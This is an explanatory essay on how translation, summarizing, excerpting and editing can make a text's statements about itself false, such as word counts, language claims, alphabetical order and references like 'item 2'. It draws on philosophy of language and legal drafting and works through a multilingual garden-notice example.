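# Keeping self-describing statements true when AI translates, summarizes or rewrites text

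## What it means for a text to describe itself

A self-describing statement is a statement in a text about a property of that same text, such as its length, its language, or the order or numbering of its parts. For example, "This sentence is made of seven words" describes itself correctly. A competent translator might render it in Spanish as "Esta frase consta de siete palabras". Each word is a correct choice, but the Spanish sentence is false because it has only six words. It uses one word, "consta", where the English uses two, "is made".

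Published language material contains the same error. Clozemaster, a language-learning site, pairs "This sentence has seven words in it", which has seven words, with "Esta frase tiene siete palabras", which has five. That mistake is harmless, but people rely more heavily on such statements elsewhere. Lawyers refer readers to "the definitions in section 2", essayists promise three arguments, grant applicants state that their abstract is 200 words long, and agencies print on the cover that a document is the French version. People now ask AI systems to translate, shorten or polish texts like these. Any of these changes can make a true self-description false, and comparing the new text with the old one sentence by sentence won't reveal the error.

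### Where the boundary runs

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can handle self-describing statements, and its examples help show which statements count. "This paper has six sections" counts. "I am Douglas Hofstadter" does not, because it refers to its author rather than to its own words. "I am a doctor" doesn't count for the same reason. Translating the letter it appears in, cutting the letter in half or moving the sentence to the end doesn't change whether the writer is a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) likewise treats a person's reference to herself with "I" as a separate topic, belonging with self-knowledge and introspection.

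"This sentence was generated by me, HAL9000", an example from Thrush and colleagues, is a borderline case. It names an author, but it counts as self-describing because it reports where the sentence itself came from. If a human translator puts it into French, HAL9000 did not generate the French sentence.

Statements about another text are also excluded. If a critic writes that *Hamlet* has five acts, translating the review does not change the play. The test is whether changing the text also changes the thing described. This draws a slightly broader boundary than Thrush and colleagues do. They wrote control items in which one sentence describes the next, and they count these as free of self-reference. If both sentences are in one document, however, an editor who rewords the second can make the first false. "The next paragraph is in Latin" is at risk in this way because it describes part of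 the document it belongs to, even though it does not describe itself.

A text can also describe itself without paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "This sentence contains four words" is simply false, whereas the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction whether one takes it as true or as untrue.

### Self-reference, mention and text pointers

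A phrase is self-referential when it refers to the sentence or text that contains it, as "this letter" does in "Please keep this letter". That request ascribes no property to the letter, so there is no description for a translator to make false. "This letter has two pages" does include a description. A text can also describe itself without a self-referential phrase, as in the footer "Page 3 of 5", so a search for "this text" or "this page" will miss some of the statements at risk.

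A writer can use a word to speak of the world or mention it to speak of the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives two examples. In "Jim went to Paris", the writer uses the name to speak of a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the writer mentions the name to speak of a word. Philosophers disagree about exactly where to draw the line, but nobody disputes cases as plain as these. An editor can normally replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man" without loss, but making that change in "'Bachelor' has eight letters" turns a true sentence into a false one.

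Self-describing statements often lack quotation marks, the usual sign that words are being mentioned. Another example from the same encyclopedia entry is "The first seven words in this sentence contain thirty-two letters". The count is right, and the sentence contains no quotation marks. Its opening phrase refers to something in the ordinary way, as "the first seven people in this queue" would, but here it refers to itself. A translator who watches only for quotation marks would miss it.

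A text pointer is an expression that identifies something by its place in the text, such as "above", "this page" or "see section 4". In *Generating Easy References*, Paraboni and van Deemter call expressions that refer to part of the document they appear in "document-deictic references". ("Deictic" expressions, like "here" and "now", refer to different things depending on where or when someone uses them.) Patient leaflets contain many of them. In *Referring Via Document Parts*, Paraboni and van Deemter (2006) compare the question "Are you allergic to any of the ingredients listed under section 5?" with a version that names the six chemicals. The pointer saves the writer from repeating a long list, but the question is then correct only if the ingredients are still listed under section 5.

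Moving a pointer can break it, just as renumbering can. In their earlier paper, Paraboni and van Deemter assume that a reader searches the part of the document containing the pointer first, then wider and wider parts around it. A reader in section 1 who meets "the picture in part B" will therefore try part B of section 1, even when the picture is in part B of section 2. Paraboni and van Deemter gave 15 people with experience of writing documents a choice between short pointers and fuller ones, such as "part C of section 2". Whenever the short pointer would have misled a reader in this way, the participants chose the fuller one. The experiment tested what writers prefer, not how readers search. Still, an editor who moves a paragraph from section 2 to section 1 can send its readers to the wrong place, even if the wording stays the same.

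### What a transformation changes

A transformation is any operation that makes a new text (the target text) from an old one (the source text). Translation changes the language. A summary keeps the main points in much less space. An excerpt keeps the words but changes their surroundings. An edit adds, cuts, reorders or rewords parts of the text. Real tasks often combine these. For example, an assistant that summarizes a German report in English changes both the language and the amount of text. Statements about length, language and numbering do not all become false under the same change.

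Rewriting an English text in plain English carries some of the same risk as translating it into Spanish, even though it seems harmless. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson treated rewording as a kind of translation, one that interprets words by means of other words of the same language. His example was turning "bachelor" into "unmarried man", a swap that can make a statement false if it depends on the number of letters.

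Even an excerpt that changes no words can become unclear without its context. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, measured how much a sentence depends on its neighbors. One example comes from a Wikipedia page on Croatia at the World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". On its own, the sentence doesn't show which team or competition is meant. To make it stand alone, a writer has to replace "Their" with "the Croatia national football team's" and add "in the FIFA World Cup". For the main part of the dataset, annotators judged 11,290 Wikipedia sentences and found that 31% could stand alone as they were, 60% needed edits like these, and 9% could not be made to stand alone with small changes. A pilot had shown that news and literary text were harder than Wikipedia.

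The study looked at pronouns and unstated settings, so it applies to self-descriptions only by analogy. But the analogy is close, because when someone pastes "this article has six sections" into an email, "this article" refers to either nothing or the wrong thing.

### Wording, meaning and truth

A transformation may preserve a statement's wording, its meaning, or its truth. People who ask for a faithful version want all three, and most of the time they don't need to distinguish them. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to make a sentence understandable out of context while "retaining its original meaning" and keeping it "as close as possible to its original form". The prompt has no separate clause about truth, and for most sentences one isn't necessary. Translating a sentence about the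 Eiffel Tower's height doesn't change the height, so a translation that keeps the meaning also keeps the truth. But when a text describes itself, translating it replaces the thing being described, so keeping the meaning may not keep the truth.

The Spanish versions of the opening case show how the three come apart.

| Spanish sentence | Number given | Actual words | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esta frase consta de siete palabras | seven | 6 | No |
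| Esta frase tiene siete palabras | seven | 5 | No |
| Esta oración está formada por siete palabras | seven | 7 | Yes |
| Esta frase consta de seis palabras | six | 6 | Yes |

The version with "está formada por" comes from SpanishDict's *siete palabras*, a page of example sentences. It keeps the number and is true, though the phrase is slightly heavier (roughly "is formed by"). A translator who had counted the words would gladly use it. Such a wording will not always exist, especially for a statement about the length of a whole essay.

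The translator kept the version with "seis" true by changing a number, which loses part of the meaning and would be a serious error in almost any other translation. The same Spanish sentence is also the correct translation of a different English sentence, "This sentence is made of six words", which is false. Someone who has only the Spanish cannot tell whether the translator changed the number to keep a true statement true or translated a false statement and made it true by accident.

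A translation can also keep a self-describing sentence true by accident. "This sentence has five words", an example from Thrush and colleagues, becomes "Esta frase tiene cinco palabras" in Spanish, which also has five words. A translator who never thought to count them would still get it right. One such correct translation is therefore weak evidence that a person or machine noticed there was anything to check.

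Choi and colleagues require a rewritten sentence, standing alone, to have the same truth-conditional meaning as the original had in its context, which means that the two must be true in exactly the same circumstances. By that standard, "Esta frase consta de siete palabras" loses the original's meaning as well as its truth, because the English sentence is true if a certain English sentence has seven words, while the Spanish one is true only if a certain Spanish sentence does. The phrase "this sentence" keeps its dictionary sense but now refers to a different sentence. It is clearer to use "meaning" only for what a bilingual reader would normally check, the sense of the words and how they fit together, and to treat truth as a separate question. Even then, a translator may have to choose between keeping the phrase "this sentence" and keeping the reference to the original sentence.

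### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one token and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because tokens do not line up with words, the model cannot simply read off the number of words in a passage. And if a summary opens with "this summary makes four points", the model wrote that line before it wrote any of the points.

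Thrush and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the unfinished sentence "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The correct ending is "is". The penultimate word so far is "sentence", but adding a word to finish the sentence makes "is" the penultimate word. The writer therefore has to describe the sentence as it will stand once it is complete. For longer texts, the practical remedy is to draft the body, count, and write the opening line last, as human writers do.

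## Why a translation cannot keep everything a self-referring sentence does

A writer can make a new text describe itself correctly by drafting first and counting afterwards. A translator must also be faithful to the source text, and these two obligations can conflict when a sentence refers to itself. In "On Self-Reference" (1970), reprinted in Bartlett's anthology *Reflexivity* (1992), the philosopher William Hart asked how one should translate "This sentence is in English" into German.

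Translating "This sentence is in English" word for word into German gives "Dieser Satz ist auf Englisch", which is false. "Dieser Satz ist auf Deutsch" is true, but it ascribes a different property to a different sentence. Hart named the English sentence "Sentence (b)" and used that name in the German: "Der Satz (b) ist auf Englisch". Like the original, this is true because Sentence (b) is in English, but it no longer refers to itself.

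### Reference or self-reference

Hart concluded that a translation can keep a sentence's reference or its self-reference, but not both. The subject of a self-referring sentence refers to that sentence, and a translation is a different sentence because it is in a different language. The translation's subject can therefore refer to the original, which loses the self-reference, or to the translation, which changes the reference. Tyler Burge reached the same result in "Self-Reference and Translation" (1978).

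Felappi and Santambrogio's *Lost in translation?* illustrates the problem with the Italian sentence "Questo enunciato non è un teorema", numbered (2). The English translation "(2) is not a theorem" still refers to the Italian sentence, so it does not refer to itself. "This sentence is not a theorem" does refer to itself, because its subject is now the English sentence.

Which loss matters more depends on the text. A theorem is a statement provable from a given set of axioms, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness proof constructs a statement that amounts to "This statement is not a theorem". If the axioms proved it, they would prove something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, they cannot prove this statement, which is therefore true. This reasoning works only if the statement is about itself, so Felappi and Santambrogio suggest that a translator of an informal account of Gödel's proof could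 give priority to preserving self-reference. A linguist's note about one particular Italian sentence would instead need the version that still refers to that sentence.

The same thing happens within a single language. One of Hart's examples is "The sixth letter in the alphabet does not occur in this sentence", which is true because the sentence contains no F. Changing "in the alphabet" to "of the alphabet" makes it false, because "of" contains an F. Another example is "This sentence contains five words", which is true. But "George believes that this sentence contains five words" has eight words, so George is wrong if "this sentence" now refers to the whole longer sentence. As with German, Hart's remedy is to replace "this sentence" with a name for the original sentence.

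### Three demands, of which a translation can meet two

In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), Saul Kripke stated the principle that if a sentence is true in its own language, any translation of it is true in the other language. "Cette phrase est en français" is true, but the English that most people would give for it, "This sentence is in French", is false. Either the principle fails here or the English is not a translation.

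Kripke assumed that his translation principle needs some restriction for indexicals, words like "you" that refer to different things on different occasions, but he did not work out the details. "Cette phrase" is at least closely related to these words. He also allowed that translators break the principle when they care more about a sentence serving the same purpose as the original than about preserving its content. In *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Nathan Salmon builds this limit into the principle by applying it only to literal translations, meaning those that preserve content. The principle then holds, but "This sentence is in French" no longer counts as a literal translation, even though a bilingual checking it word by word would find nothing to correct.

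A translator would like the English version to refer to itself, keep the meaning of the predicate ("is in French"), and stay true. It can do any two of these, but not all three.

| Demand dropped | English version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It refers to itself | The sentence "Cette phrase est en français" is in French | True, but only about the French sentence |
| The predicate keeps its meaning | This sentence is in English | True, but it names a different language |
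| It stays true | This sentence is in French | False |

An English translation of a French sentence that describes itself as French cannot keep the self-reference, keep the description and stay true, because an English sentence that describes itself as French is false however it is worded. Translators and AI assistants therefore have to choose which of the three to give up. An attributed statement drops the self-reference and explicitly applies the description to the source text. A re-aimed statement, such as "This sentence is in English", changes the description so that it is true of the target text.

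Hart's and Burge's result covers every self-referring sentence, but the three demands conflict only when the translation changes the property that the sentence describes. "This sentence has five words" happens to stay true in Spanish. The Spanish version refers to itself instead of the English sentence, but it meets all three demands and no reader loses anything.

A word-for-word translation can also turn a false sentence into a true one. "Cette phrase est en anglais" is false, but its English version, "This sentence is in English", is true. Kripke's principle as worded applies only to translations of true sentences, so this translation doesn't violate it. Translating the English sentence back into French does, because a true sentence becomes false.

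Attributed statements also cause problems when they are translated back. Hart observed that if "Der Satz (b) ist auf Englisch" is a good German version of "This sentence is in English", it is surely also a good version of "Sentence (b) is in English". So either one German sentence has two English translations that differ in meaning, or the two English sentences mean the same thing although only one refers to itself. Hart did not choose between these possibilities. When someone checks a translation by translating it back, an attributed statement will probably come back without its self-reference.

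### Tsohatzidis's puzzle

Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a declarative sentence is its truth condition, that is, what has to be the case for it to be true. Tsohatzidis (2013), in *Self-Reference and the Divorce Between Meaning and Truth*, uses self-referring sentences to argue that this is wrong. His main pair is:

- The sentence hereby uttered is an example of an English sentence.
- Der hiermit ausgesprochene Satz ist ein Beispiel eines englischen Satzes.

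The two subjects have the same meaning, and so do the two predicates. If the meaning of a sentence comes from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together, the two sentences mean the same. Yet the English one is true and the German one is false. Each is true only if it is itself an English sentence, so they have different truth conditions, and meaning must be something other than a truth condition. (In a revised version, Tsohatzidis (2020) changed "uttered" to "formulated" and kept the argument.)

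He also finds pairs within English. "The sentence hereby uttered contains exactly eight words" is true, but its passive version, "Exactly eight words are contained in the sentence hereby uttered", has ten words and is false. "The sentence hereby uttered isn't one that doesn't contain any contractions" is true, but becomes false if a copy editor changes the contractions to "is not" and "does not".

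Tsohatzidis considers several ways to explain away the puzzle, including treating it as the familiar problem of indexicals. He objects that "I am German" has no truth condition until somebody utters it, and then has a different one for each speaker, whereas his English sentence has the same truth condition whoever utters it. That is right about the whole sentence but less convincing about its subject, because he grants that "the sentence hereby uttered" refers to something different in each sentence that contains it, much as "I" refers to someone different for each speaker. David Kaplan's standard account of indexicals separates the fixed rule for using an expression from what the expression refers to on a given occasion. On this account, the English and German phrases share a rule but refer to different sentences. This doesn't rescue the view that meaning is a truth condition, because, as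 Tsohatzidis notes, Kaplan's account has already abandoned that view.

Tsohatzidis's sentences have consistent truth conditions and describe only language, length and grammar, so the trouble doesn't come from the liar paradox, which is another suggested explanation. He also rejects, surely correctly, the idea that they are not proper sentences.

The strongest reply is that the English and German sentences do not mean the same thing. Tsohatzidis answers that they do not differ in any sense of "meaning". This is too strong, since they differ in the truth-conditional sense that Choi and colleagues use. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "meaning", and a translator does not need to settle it, because both sides agree that the words correspond and the truth values differ.

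### Why translators translate quoted words

Translators usually translate the words and sentences that a text mentions, although strict fidelity would seem to require leaving them in the original language, since the text is about those very words. The German philosopher Gottlob Frege wrote that the thought in "der Morgenstern ist ein von der Sonne beleuchteter Körper" differs from the thought in the same sentence with "der Abendstern", because someone might not know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. According to Felappi and Santambrogio, every published translation puts the quoted sentences into the reader's language, so English readers get "The morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun" and the same sentence with "The evening star".

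Felappi and Santambrogio set out Salmon's distinction between pragmatic and semantic translation. A pragmatic translation puts the two German sentences Frege mentions into English. This gets his point across to people who read no German, but the translation refers to two English sentences that Frege never mentioned. A semantic translation would preserve what the original literally states, so it would leave both sentences in German, and readers without German would miss the point.

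On Salmon's approach, the attributed version of "Cette phrase est en français" is the semantic translation, because it is still about the French sentence. The re-aimed version is a pragmatic translation, and a good one if the author only wanted an example of a sentence that correctly names its own language.

Frege's remark stays true when his quotations are translated, because what he noticed about the German pair also holds for the English pair. But translation can make a report of a historical quotation false. Kripke's example is the report that Patrick Henry said, "Give me liberty or give me death!" The report is presumably true, but if a translator puts Henry's words into another language, it becomes false, strictly speaking, because Henry spoke English. Kripke thought this mostly harmless because the reader probably knows Henry spoke English, and cares more about what he meant than about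 his exact words.

A remark about a word's spelling, length, sound or language often becomes false when the word is translated, because the new word seldom has the same property. "'Chien' has five letters" is true, but replacing "chien" with "dog" makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "German" is not a German word but "deutsch" is. So a translator who puts all of "'German' is not a German word" into German, including the quoted word, makes a true remark false.

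Even a translation that stays true can lose either the triviality of the original or its information. "'Red' means red" looks trivial to an English speaker. The German translation "'Red' heißt rot" is not trivial, because it gives the reader a fact about English. "'Rot' heißt rot" is trivial again but, as Wertheimer points out, it refers to a German word, so it doesn't carry the same information.

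Felappi and Santambrogio also discuss a well-known example from the philosopher W. V. Quine that has no quotation marks: "Giorgione was so-called because of his size". Giorgione, roughly "Big George", was a nickname of the painter Barbarelli. If an editor who prefers surnames changes the sentence to "Barbarelli was so-called because of his size", it is still about the same man but is now false, because "so" refers to the name before it.

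### Objections

One could resist this argument by denying that self-reference is part of the thought a sentence expresses. "(2) is not a theorem" would then express everything the Italian sentence did. This view is more plausible for plainer examples. Hart himself remarked that "This sentence is in English" and "Sentence (b) is in English" could be said to be true for exactly the same reason.

This view is harder to maintain when an argument depends on the self-reference, as Gödel's proof does. Gaifman (1992) gives a general reason to doubt it. Suppose that line 1 of a page reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true", and line 2 repeats those words. Line 1 is a liar sentence, but line 2 looks like a sensible comment on it. Gaifman concludes that what an occurrence of a sentence expresses depends partly on which other occurrences it refers to, and which ones those refer to in turn.

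Logicians have not settled whether self-reference is part of the thought a sentence expresses. Slater (2011), in *Translatable Self-Reference*, imagines that Socrates utters only "Socrates utters a falsehood" and that Plato utters the same words about him. On an approach that Stephen Read revived from the medieval logician Thomas Bradwardine, the two men express different propositions, because only Socrates refers to his own utterance. Slater sees problems with that consequence and offers an analysis that avoids it. A translator doesn't need to wait for the outcome, because Hart's and Burge's result is about what the words refer to and holds on either view. If self-reference is not part of the thought, that is a reason to prefer attributed statements, but a translation still can't keep both.

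Suppose instead that the thought includes both the reference and the self-reference. Then no English sentence can express the thought in "Questo enunciato non è un teorema", and the thought seems to belong to Italian. Felappi and Santambrogio raise this possibility, which conflicts with the common view that propositions belong to no particular language. It also conflicts with the thesis that whatever a sentence means in one language, every other language has a sentence that means the same. Enos (2022) traces this thesis through Frege, Jakobson and others in *Philosophy and Translatability* and concludes that it is badly posed, partly because it is so hard to say where one language stops and another begins.

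The consequence for self-descriptions is milder than it sounds. An English speaker can write "The Italian sentence 'Questo enunciato non è un teorema' refers to itself and describes itself as not being a theorem". English can fully describe the Italian sentence this way, but the description is a different sentence, so it reports the self-reference without performing it. That difference may matter in a joke or a proof, but it usually doesn't in a notice about which language a document is in.

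Felappi and Santambrogio allow that translation may be a matter of negotiation, often with no single best result, and Hart's advice fits that view. For "This sentence is in English" by itself, he preferred the attributed German version. For a German translation of his whole paper, he wanted the re-aimed version, with "English" and "German" swapped throughout, even inside quotation marks, so that his examples would still illustrate his points. The right version of a sentence can therefore depend on the text around it.

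But negotiation cannot make a false translation true. A translator may be right to choose an attributed statement in one setting and a re-aimed one in another, and some settings, such as an article about translation errors, even call for the false version. In all of these settings, "This sentence is in French" is false, and anyone can check that without a theory of meaning.

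## Which self-descriptions break, and under which change

Counting will show whether a self-description has become false, but someone editing a long document needs to know which sentences to check. A self-description carried over unchanged stays true only if the edit or translation preserves the property it states. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it can make statements about the paper's language, word count, spelling or alphabetical order false. It normally keeps the sections, so "This paper has six sections" is safe. Deleting a section makes that sentence false, but a statement that the paper is in English stays true.

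The rule is close to a truism, but it makes people look at the thing described as well as the wording. A statement that fails the test can stay true by luck, so someone has to check it.

### A notice that describes itself

This notice for a garden gate contains seven self-descriptions:

> This notice is in English and has forty words. Please keep the three things below, listed in alphabetical order, out of the garden.
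>
> 1. Alcohol
> 2. Bicycles
> 3. Dogs
>
> Item 2 does not apply to young children. Last updated on 4 May 2026.

The notice is in English. It has 40 words, counting each number in the sentences as a word and leaving out the item labels. It lists three things in alphabetical order below the sentence that announces them. Item 2 is bicycles, so young children may bring theirs. Suppose the date is right too.

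In June someone translates the notice into French, choosing a normal equivalent for every phrase. The false parts are in bold:

> Cet avis est **en anglais** et compte **quarante mots**. Merci de laisser hors du jardin les trois choses ci-dessous, énumérées **par ordre alphabétique**.
>
> 1. Alcool
> 2. Vélos
> 3. Chiens
>
> Le point 2 ne s'applique pas aux jeunes enfants. Dernière mise à jour le 4 mai 2026.

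The French notice has 43 words, or 44 if "s'applique" counts as two, and "Vélos" should come after "Chiens" alphabetically. The number of things, their position and the reference to item 2 are still right because the translator kept the list as it was. The date is arguable, since the rules have not changed since May but the French text did not exist then.

A summarizer might drop the list, as summarizers of longer documents often must, and keep the sentences around it. Here italics mark pointers that lead nowhere:

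> This notice is in English and has **forty words**. Please keep the three things *below* out of the garden. *Item 2* does not apply to young children.

This version has 27 words, not forty. If it replaces the original on the gate, visitors will not learn what to leave at home. Under the heading "Summary of the garden notice", a reader could take "this notice" to mean the original, which would make "forty words" true. A better summary, with no self-descriptions to go wrong, is "Keep alcohol, bicycles and dogs out of the garden, though young children may bring bicycles".

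Finally, suppose that the garden's owners decide in June to allow alcohol. They delete the first item from the English notice, and their software renumbers the list:

> This notice is in English and has **forty words**. Please keep the **three things** below, listed in alphabetical order, out of the garden.
>
> 1. Bicycles
> 2. Dogs
>
> *Item 2* does not apply to young children. **Last updated on 4 May 2026.**

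Removing one word has made three statements false, because the notice now has 39 words, lists two things and was changed in June. It has also reversed the exception, so young children may now bring dogs but not bicycles, even though the sentence stating the exception is unchanged. The list is still in alphabetical order, because removing any item from a sorted list leaves the rest sorted.

### Four kinds of failure

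A false statement, such as "forty words" on a notice that has 43, is the easiest failure to prove, because anyone can count the words. But few readers will, so the error may last for years.

A reference to text that is no longer there is easier to notice. A visitor who reads "the three things below" and sees nothing below knows that something is missing, even if she cannot tell what.

A pointer to the wrong target is worse, because readers get no such warning. "Item 2 does not apply to young children" still makes sense if item 2 is dogs rather than the intended item. Excerpting can cause the same problem if someone pastes that sentence into a newsletter with its own numbered list, because readers will find a different item 2 there.

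A statement that is true only by luck misleads nobody, but it shows that the process failed to check something. The list would be "Alkohol, Fahrräder, Hunde" in German and "Alcohol, Bicicletas, Perros" in Spanish, and both happen to be in alphabetical order. "This sentence has five words" stays true in French ("Cette phrase a cinq mots"), German ("Dieser Satz hat fünf Wörter") and Spanish because all four languages build this sentence the same way. "There are five words here" is also true in English, but the French "Il y a cinq mots ici" has six words and the Spanish "Aquí hay cinco palabras" has four.

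### Language, length and number

The closest existing classification is by Thrush and colleagues, who label their examples with ten tags, such as numerical operations (62 examples), location of an element (55) and parts of words (48). The tags record what a person has to know to judge a sentence, which does not predict what will break it. For example, judging "This paper has six sections" and "The number of words in this sentence is nine" requires counting in both cases, but translation endangers only the second statement. Predicting failures requires sorting statements by the property they describe.

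Statements about the text's language are the simplest case. Translation makes them false, while a summary, excerpt or edit in the same language leaves them true. They are hard to notice, though. The title of Kaplan (2006), *Cette phrase en français est difficile à traduire en anglais*, comes from an example in a column by Douglas Hofstadter. The sentence is mainly about how hard it is to translate and mentions French only in passing. Its literal translation, "This sentence in French is hard to translate into English", is wrong because the sentence is no longer in French.

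Sometimes a line breaks in translation even though it doesn't name its own language. A reader commenting on Kaplan's post recalled the Japanese film *Whisper of the Heart*, in which a schoolgirl translates the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" into Japanese for her friends. One of them asks why they don't just sing it in English. The question makes little sense in the English dub, because the girls are already speaking English.

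A sentence can also describe the language of one of its parts. "The penultimate word of this sentence is in the Español language", from Thrush and colleagues, is true because "Español" is a Spanish word. The sentence would stay true in a Spanish translation, but every other word would then be Spanish too.

Almost any change to a text can make its counts of words, letters or characters false. Letter counts are the most fragile. In a sentence that lists how often each of its letters occurs, changing "seven" to "eight" removes two e's and adds one, so correcting one count can make another wrong. A translator can't copy the numbers and can't simply recount either, because writing in the new numbers changes the letters again. *In Quest of a Pangram* (Sallows, 1992) describes the journalist Rudy Kousbroek's Dutch translation of one of Sallows's sentences as "astonishing".

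An announced number of items, such as "three reasons", stays true if a translator keeps all the reasons, but not if a summarizer merges two of them or an editor adds one. In legal drafting, one addition can also change the numbering of later articles. A Japanese ordinance inserted "the following seven articles" after article 12-2-3 and so moved the old article 12-2-4 to 12-2-11. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *地方税法施行規則等の一部を改正する省令の一部を改正する省令案*, a draft amendment to that ordinance, raised the number of new articles to eight. The draft therefore had to supply the extra article, change "seven" to "eight", and change "12-2-11" to "12-2-12".

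### Position, order and numbered references

Text pointers are common in explanatory writing. In *Determiner-Established Deixis to Communicative Artifacts in Pedagogical Text*, Wilson and Oberlander (2014) searched 122 online textbooks for phrases beginning with "this", "that", "these" or "those". After removing repeated boilerplate, they had 7,613 phrases, in which the most frequent nouns were "page" and "book". They read a random tenth and estimated that 48% referred to a part of the text, an illustration or an idea in it. That is an average of about 30 per textbook, not counting pointers such as "above", "below" or "see section 4".

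Some of these phrases break more easily than others. "That idea has been challenged by many", one of Wilson and Oberlander's examples, needs only the idea to appear nearby, in any wording, while "Quantities in these figures are approximate" needs the figures themselves. Webber (1991), in *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis*, reports a similar distinction that the linguist John Lyons drew between pointing to an utterance itself and pointing to what it expresses. A reference to what a passage expresses will usually survive translation or careful rewording, but a remark about its wording may not.

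Words for position differ in the same way. "Above" and "below" can mean "earlier" and "later" as well as places on a page. *Understanding SC 1.3.3 Sensory Characteristics (Level A)*, a web accessibility guide from the standards body W3C, accepts "choose one of the links below" in languages where "below" can mean "later", provided that the links do come later and the reference is unambiguous. A blind reader listening to the page can follow that instruction. "Button to the right", with no other information, fails the standard because it depends on the layout. It also breaks when a wide page is narrowed to fit a phone. Any change in length or page size can make "this page" or "overleaf" wrong.

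Japanese regulations show that a change of layout alone can break self-descriptions. Vertical Japanese text runs from top to bottom in lines ordered from right to left, so whatever comes next is on the left. Shimane Prefecture converted its vertical rules to horizontal ones all at once in January 2004, under its *島根県規則の左横書きの実施等に関する規則* (2003). The old right became the top and the old top became the left, so "left" had to be replaced with "next", "right" with "above", and "upper column" with "left column". These replacements applied only where the word showed a position or direction on the page, and not in tables that stayed vertical. The Tokushima Prefectural Assembly's *徳島県議会規程の形式を左横書きに改正する等の規程* (2026) prescribes the same rotation for the assembly's own rules.

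"The left" would have been wrong throughout these conversions, even though nobody translated or shortened anything. Shimane's rule has the same weakness. The prefecture published it in vertical text, with an instruction for officials to replace what is in the upper column of its table with what is in the lower column. Anyone who sets the rule horizontally has to change "upper" and "lower" too.

The Shimane conversion also relabeled items, which could easily have left references pointing to the wrong items. The rule's own sub-items are labeled イ, ロ, ハ and ニ, from a traditional ordering of the Japanese syllables in which イ comes first. The new labels follow the modern order, ア, イ, ウ, in which イ comes second. If officials had relabeled the items but not the references to them, a reference to item イ would have led to the second item instead of the first. The rule changes both together, except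 in passages that cite national laws and orders, presumably because those texts keep their old labels.

References by number usually survive translation because translators keep the numbering. They are most at risk from insertions and deletions. Saitama Prefecture's 2024 amendment to its care home standards, *埼玉県軽費老人ホーム、特別養護老人ホーム等の設備及び運営に関する基準を定める条例の一部を改正する条例*, had to change a reference in article 10 from article 17(3) to article 17(4). The table of contents, which consists entirely of self-description, also had an article number changed.

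Translation can break a statement that a list is in alphabetical order, as the garden notice shows, but not a statement that it is ordered by date or importance. Excerpting a list or deleting items preserves all three orders, but adding items may not. Rewording an item can also break alphabetical order. If an editor changes "bicycles" to "pedal cycles" in the English notice, P comes before D even though no item has moved.

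### Sound, spelling and history

Some self-descriptions depend on features that an editor would normally correct. Cut the Knot's *Self-reference* quotes one from Hofstadter: "Thit sentence is not self-referential because 'thit' is not a word". Correcting "thit" to "this" makes the sentence false, because "this" is a word and the sentence now refers to itself. Another of his sentences stops partway through a name: "This sentence will end before you can say 'Jack Rob". Completing the name Jack Robinson makes it false. Thrush and colleagues have a sentence that describes its own words, except those at the end, as misspelled, and a spellchecker would make it false.

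Translation removes most rhymes and acrostics, so a line such as "the first letters of this poem spell her name" is unlikely to stay true. Deleting or reordering lines also breaks an acrostic, and new line breaks can too. But a text can lose a formal effect without any statement becoming false. In the passage that Kaplan quotes, Hofstadter complains that a literal French version of the title *All the President's Men* loses its echo of "Humpty Dumpty", although the title never claimed to have one.

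Any transformation can break a statement about a text's history, because it adds an event to that history. "Unedited" becomes false when someone edits the text. "Written by hand" becomes false when someone types the letter out, even if the wording and punctuation stay the same. Statements about who published a text can also break. W3C's *Requirements for Japanese Text Layout* names the working group that published it, which would be false of an outsider's translation. The document also describes itself as a draft that W3C may update or replace at any time. This can become false without any transformation, because an old copy will still contain the word "draft" after W3C finishes or withdraws the document.

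Words like "document" and "book" can keep some of these statements true, because they can refer to a work in all its versions as well as to one particular text. W3C (2011) stated in an earlier version of the same guide that the document "was also developed bilingually, and is published bilingually", in English and Japanese. If "the document" means the work, the statement is true in both languages. It would still be true of W3C's work in a Korean translation published on its own, though a reader might reasonably look for a second language in the Korean edition.

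The table applies the rule to each class, assuming the statement enters the target text word for word. "Safe" means the change cannot normally make the statement false, and "at risk" means someone has to check.

| Property stated | Translation | Summary | Excerpt | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language ("in English") | False | Safe in the same language | Safe | Safe |
| Words, letters, characters ("forty words") | At risk, usually false | False | False | At risk from almost any change |
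| Announced items ("three reasons") | Safe | At risk if it drops or merges items | At risk if it leaves items out | At risk if it adds, cuts or merges items |
| Position and layout ("below", "on the left", "this page") | "Below" is usually safe; sides and pages are at risk | Often no target | Often no target | At risk if parts or pages move |
| Order ("in alphabetical order") | Alphabetical order at risk; order by date safe | Safe if it keeps the sequence and the names | Safe | Cuts are safe; additions and rewording are at risk |
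| Numbered references ("item 2") | Safe if the numbering stays | Often no target | No target, or a wrong one in the new setting | Wrong target after renumbering |
| Sound and spelling (a rhyme, an acrostic, a typo) | Usually false | Usually false | At risk | False if it changes the feature described |
| History ("unedited", "last updated") | At risk | "Unedited" is false; dates are at risk | At risk | Usually false |

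### Hard cases

A word count depends on agreement about how to divide the text into words. People can disagree slightly about French, as with "s'applique", and more about Japanese, which normally has no spaces between words. For example, "This sentence has five words" could become "この文には単語が五つあります". Japanese school grammar divides this into nine words, because it counts particles such as に and は separately. It also recognizes a larger unit, a word together with its particles, and the sentence has five of these. Books for beginners often put spaces between these larger units, so a beginner could count five words in a sentence where a teacher would count nine.

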